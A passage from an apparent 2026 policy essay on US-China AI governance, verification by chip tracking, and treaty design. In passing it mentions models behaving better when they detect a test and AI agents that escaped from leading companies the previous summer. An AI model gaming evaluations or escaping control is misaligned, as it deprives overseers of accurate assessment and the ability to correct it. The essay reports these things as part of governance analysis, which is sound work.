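No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) China's account mentions the two countries keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to leave decisions about using nuclear weapons to humans, according to the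 same article. Bessent's version would cover many more operations, but it is vaguer, because an officer takes part in the decision whether they approve a hundred targets at once from a machine's list or spend an hour on each.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details about their content or timing. In Shenzhen, Trump had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two positions are consistent if by "joint guardrails" he means rules that the two presidents agree on, without a wider body to run them.

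The AI dialogue was due to meet on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), but neither government seems to have published an outcome by early December. The G20 summit in Miami does not open until 14 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article for German investors, lists AI regulation among the topics for Trump and Xi to discuss there. The G20 as a whole is less promising, since sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) said the United States had hollowed out the summit's agenda.

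### The two countries that matter most are in different groups

Restricting AI looks more like limiting carbon dioxide than banning landmines, because one country can cancel out everyone else's restraint. If nine governments restrain their companies but an American or Chinese laboratory carries on, the most dangerous model still gets built.

The United States and China now discuss AI at the highest level, and they met three times in 2026 before Miami, which is progress on 2025. But neither endorsed the Call for Control or the Paris Call. China has its organisation in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), its members want to promote cooperation and "global governance", which the American delegation rejected in New Delhi. This looks like a Battle of the Sexes game, because both sides might accept some rules but each prefers its own forum.

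The talks also depend heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". But Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and Guo Shan, an economist interviewed by CNA, thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue, and United Daily News reports that officials prepare the AI talks within the trade negotiations. A trade dispute could therefore interrupt the AI talks, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

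Companies are closer to full participation than governments. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call, while Google, Meta and xAI signed the Accord. No Chinese developer signed either.

### Verification: chips, tests and inspectors

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. This gives inspectors something physical to count. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit worked out how they could use it:

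1. Governments keep track of advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that they know who owns them.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
3. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run.
4. Inspectors pick some chips at random, and check that the snapshots fit the record by repeating small parts of the training.

Inspectors can detect even a small violation by checking a few hundred chips at random. Suppose a developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips, the chance that they miss every chip used in that run is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. They need roughly the same number of checks whether the site holds ten thousand chips or a million.

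But this works only for chips the inspectors know about. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, forecast that China would get about 7 percent of its advanced computing power from smuggled chips by the end of 2027, and nearly a third from renting data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Smuggled chips would not appear in any register. The rented chips are in countries such as Malaysia, so an agreement between the United States and China would also need those countries' consent. Rival states have not yet tried a scheme like Shavit's on each other.

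Tests of finished models are easier to arrange, and the British and American institutes already run them. These tests can show what a particular model can do, but they cannot rule out that the developer has a stronger one. A capable enough model might also behave better when it detects a test. The Paris signatories want to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which would at least let outsiders compare results.

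Inspections inside laboratories would fill some of these gaps, but companies fear losing their secrets, as chemical manufacturers did before they accepted inspectors. AI companies have more to lose from a leak, because a thief who copies a model's weights has the whole product, while one who steals a chemical formula still needs a factory. Some AI companies are inviting in outside evaluators, though choosing an evaluator is not the same as accepting an inspector. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the consulting firm Accenture on independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

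For now, the military understanding from Shenzhen has no verification. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, since an inspector cannot tell by looking at a missile whether a human or an AI will decide to fire it.

### What restraint would cost

Most of the recent promises require little sacrifice. A developer can report incidents and share its test methods without falling behind competitors, and a government that never planned to let a machine control its nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising to keep a person in charge of them.

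An agreement to build less AI would be harder to sustain, because a company that stops training still has to pay for its data centres, and its government may fear losing a military lead. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good".

There are some signs that limits on AI are becoming easier to accept. In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, and KJZZ reports that voters of both parties showed in the midterm elections that they oppose the unlimited growth of data centres. I would not give the voters' opposition much weight, because they may dislike noise and electricity bills more than advanced AI.

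CFC producers could sell substitutes. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a safer way to build equally capable models, but nobody can promise that one will be found.

### Leverage over countries that stay out

The ozone treaty's members restricted trade with outsiders, and the United States has a similar tool in its control over advanced chips. It tightened that control just before the Shenzhen meeting, with a rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. Exporters need a licence under the rule to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies based in the United States are exempt.

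But the ozone restrictions ended for any country that joined the treaty. China cannot get American chips by accepting safety rules, so the export controls encourage it to make its own chips but not to accept limits. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few of the chips they are still allowed to buy because they are trying to build their own, although he thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, the United States has leverage over China, but that leverage will shrink. Trump has suggested selling China more powerful Nvidia chips in two or three years. He could have asked for inspections in exchange, but CNA's account of the offer mentions no such condition.

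China has leverage too. It supplies much of the world's rare earths, and it restricted their export in 2025 after an earlier round of American controls. The countries that supply the chip industry also disagree with each other. The Netherlands is home to the leading maker of chip-making machines, and its foreign minister opposes an American bill to restrict sales of such equipment to China, according to El Balad (2026). He said so on a visit to Beijing that also produced a joint statement in favour of international governance of military AI. The Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call, so it may be better placed than most countries to carry ideas between the groups.

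### Thresholds, standing bodies and dates

In laboratory experiments, groups usually avoided a catastrophe when they knew the threshold that would trigger it, and usually failed when they didn't. No government knows that threshold for AI. The ministers who met in Seoul hoped to propose thresholds by February 2025 but did not, and the Call for Control leaves proposing them to an institution that does not exist.

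Lawmakers have settled for measuring how much computation goes into training a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 calculations, and California's law applies from 10^26. These thresholds are easy to check, but they mark where legal duties begin, and nobody claims that a model becomes dangerous at exactly that point. Governments can sometimes avoid the problem with a rule that needs no measurement, such as a ban on machines deciding to launch nuclear weapons. That may be why Biden and Xi could agree on this rule when US-China relations were poor.

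AI has plenty of standing bodies. The Paris signatories want to use the international network of AI institutes, which includes the United States but not China. The UN has a scientific panel on AI, which warned in September that existing safeguards were "unravelling". Shanghai will have its organisation, and Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. But there is no body in which American and Chinese officials can compare evidence about frontier models and then negotiate limits, though the two countries' own dialogue might become one.

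No government has accepted a date for treaty talks. The closest commitment in 2026 was a promise to hold another US-China dialogue in November, similar to the one at Bletchley to meet again. Governments tend to keep such promises. In 1985 the ozone negotiators also had a task, a host and a target year for a protocol. Participants in the Geneva summit could agree on all three if they wanted a treaty.

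### Whether AI is the kind of race that trust can stop

In the two-state game, where shared restraint is worth 4, a declaration could help if racing alone is worth 3 but not if it is worth 5. Which case applies to AI depends on how likely a government thinks disaster is.

Suppose racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but carries a chance q of losing control of the technology, an outcome worth 0. Racing alone is then worth 5(1 − q) on average, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint if q is above 20 percent. If losing control is worth −15, the average is 5 − 20q, which falls below 4 if q is above 5 percent. Holding back alone offers no protection, because a disaster caused by the rival would harm both sides. Each side would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, which would make this an assurance game.

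People disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of the decade above 10 percent, according to The Straits Times. A government that believed him might want mutual restraint, while one that thinks the technology is almost completely good would be more likely to race.

Both governments currently act as if racing on chips and capabilities benefits them. On incidents and nuclear launch decisions, they act as if they would both rather be safe, so a promise between them could be useful there even without much enforcement. More accidents might move other subjects into this second group, as new measurements did for ozone. But accidents might also convince each side that it must not let the other win the race.

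### Whether a treaty could keep up

Negotiators needed fourteen months for the landmine treaty and about 25 years for the chemical weapons treaty. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing power needed would fall to less than a third in the fourteen months the landmine treaty took, and by a factor of about 180 in five years. Their range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the five-year factor could be anywhere from about 20 to about 4,000.

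A treaty with a fixed limit on computing power could therefore be out of date before it took effect. This is more a reason to keep the number out of the treaty's text than to reject a treaty altogether. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its limits without a new round of ratification, and an AI treaty could allow the same. Verification would still get harder each year, because a forbidden training run would need fewer chips and be easier to hide.

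### Four courses for governments

Supporters of a treaty now argue that voluntary promises fail when they become burdensome, and that public alarm after the summer gives governments a chance to act that may not last. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, published a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and keep track of chips. The draft includes serious verification measures, but it assumes that the two powers will agree, which is the hardest part to achieve. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). A framework convention on incident reporting would be a more modest start. If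 it contained only procedures, an American president might be able to join without Senate approval, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement.

Others would build on the declarations. The Paris signatories cite the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork, and they added new promises on shutdown and whistleblowers. This approach keeps willing governments and companies working together while the large powers decide what to do. It could also end up like the G20's promise on fuel subsidies, which leaders repeated for years without defining. A few deadlines would make that less likely, and any signatory could set them without China's permission.

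A narrow arrangement between Washington and Beijing has the advantage of including the countries that matter most. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by AFP, gives the best reason for it. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how the first government could show that it had not ordered an attack. A telephone line would help, provided the two sides had agreed on what to report. In *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue for regular talks before an emergency. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for Caixin, a Chinese business publication, wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a system. Similarly, Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should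 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The United States and China have a useful precedent in their 1998 agreement to prevent accidents between their ships and aircraft. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that their officers met under it again in November 2026, so such a channel can last for 28 years and through several changes of leader. But China suspended the meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the American House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The channel was therefore unavailable during the kind of quarrel in which an accident would have been most dangerous.

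The argument against a global regime comes mainly from the Trump administration, which holds that international rules would hold back a technology with enormous benefits and might cause the United States to lose its lead. Governments can also act faster alone, as the United States did when it ordered the suspension of Fable 5. This argument is reasonable for risks that a country can control at home. But without international rules, a country has no good way to deal with a model that another country builds, except to stay ahead of it. A lead would not have stopped the agents that escaped last summer, because they came from the leading companies.

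William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expected US-China relations to become more "tit-for-tat" once the new Congress meets in January. Guo thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had already made talks on AI safety less likely, because Chinese officials no longer know whom to talk to in Washington.
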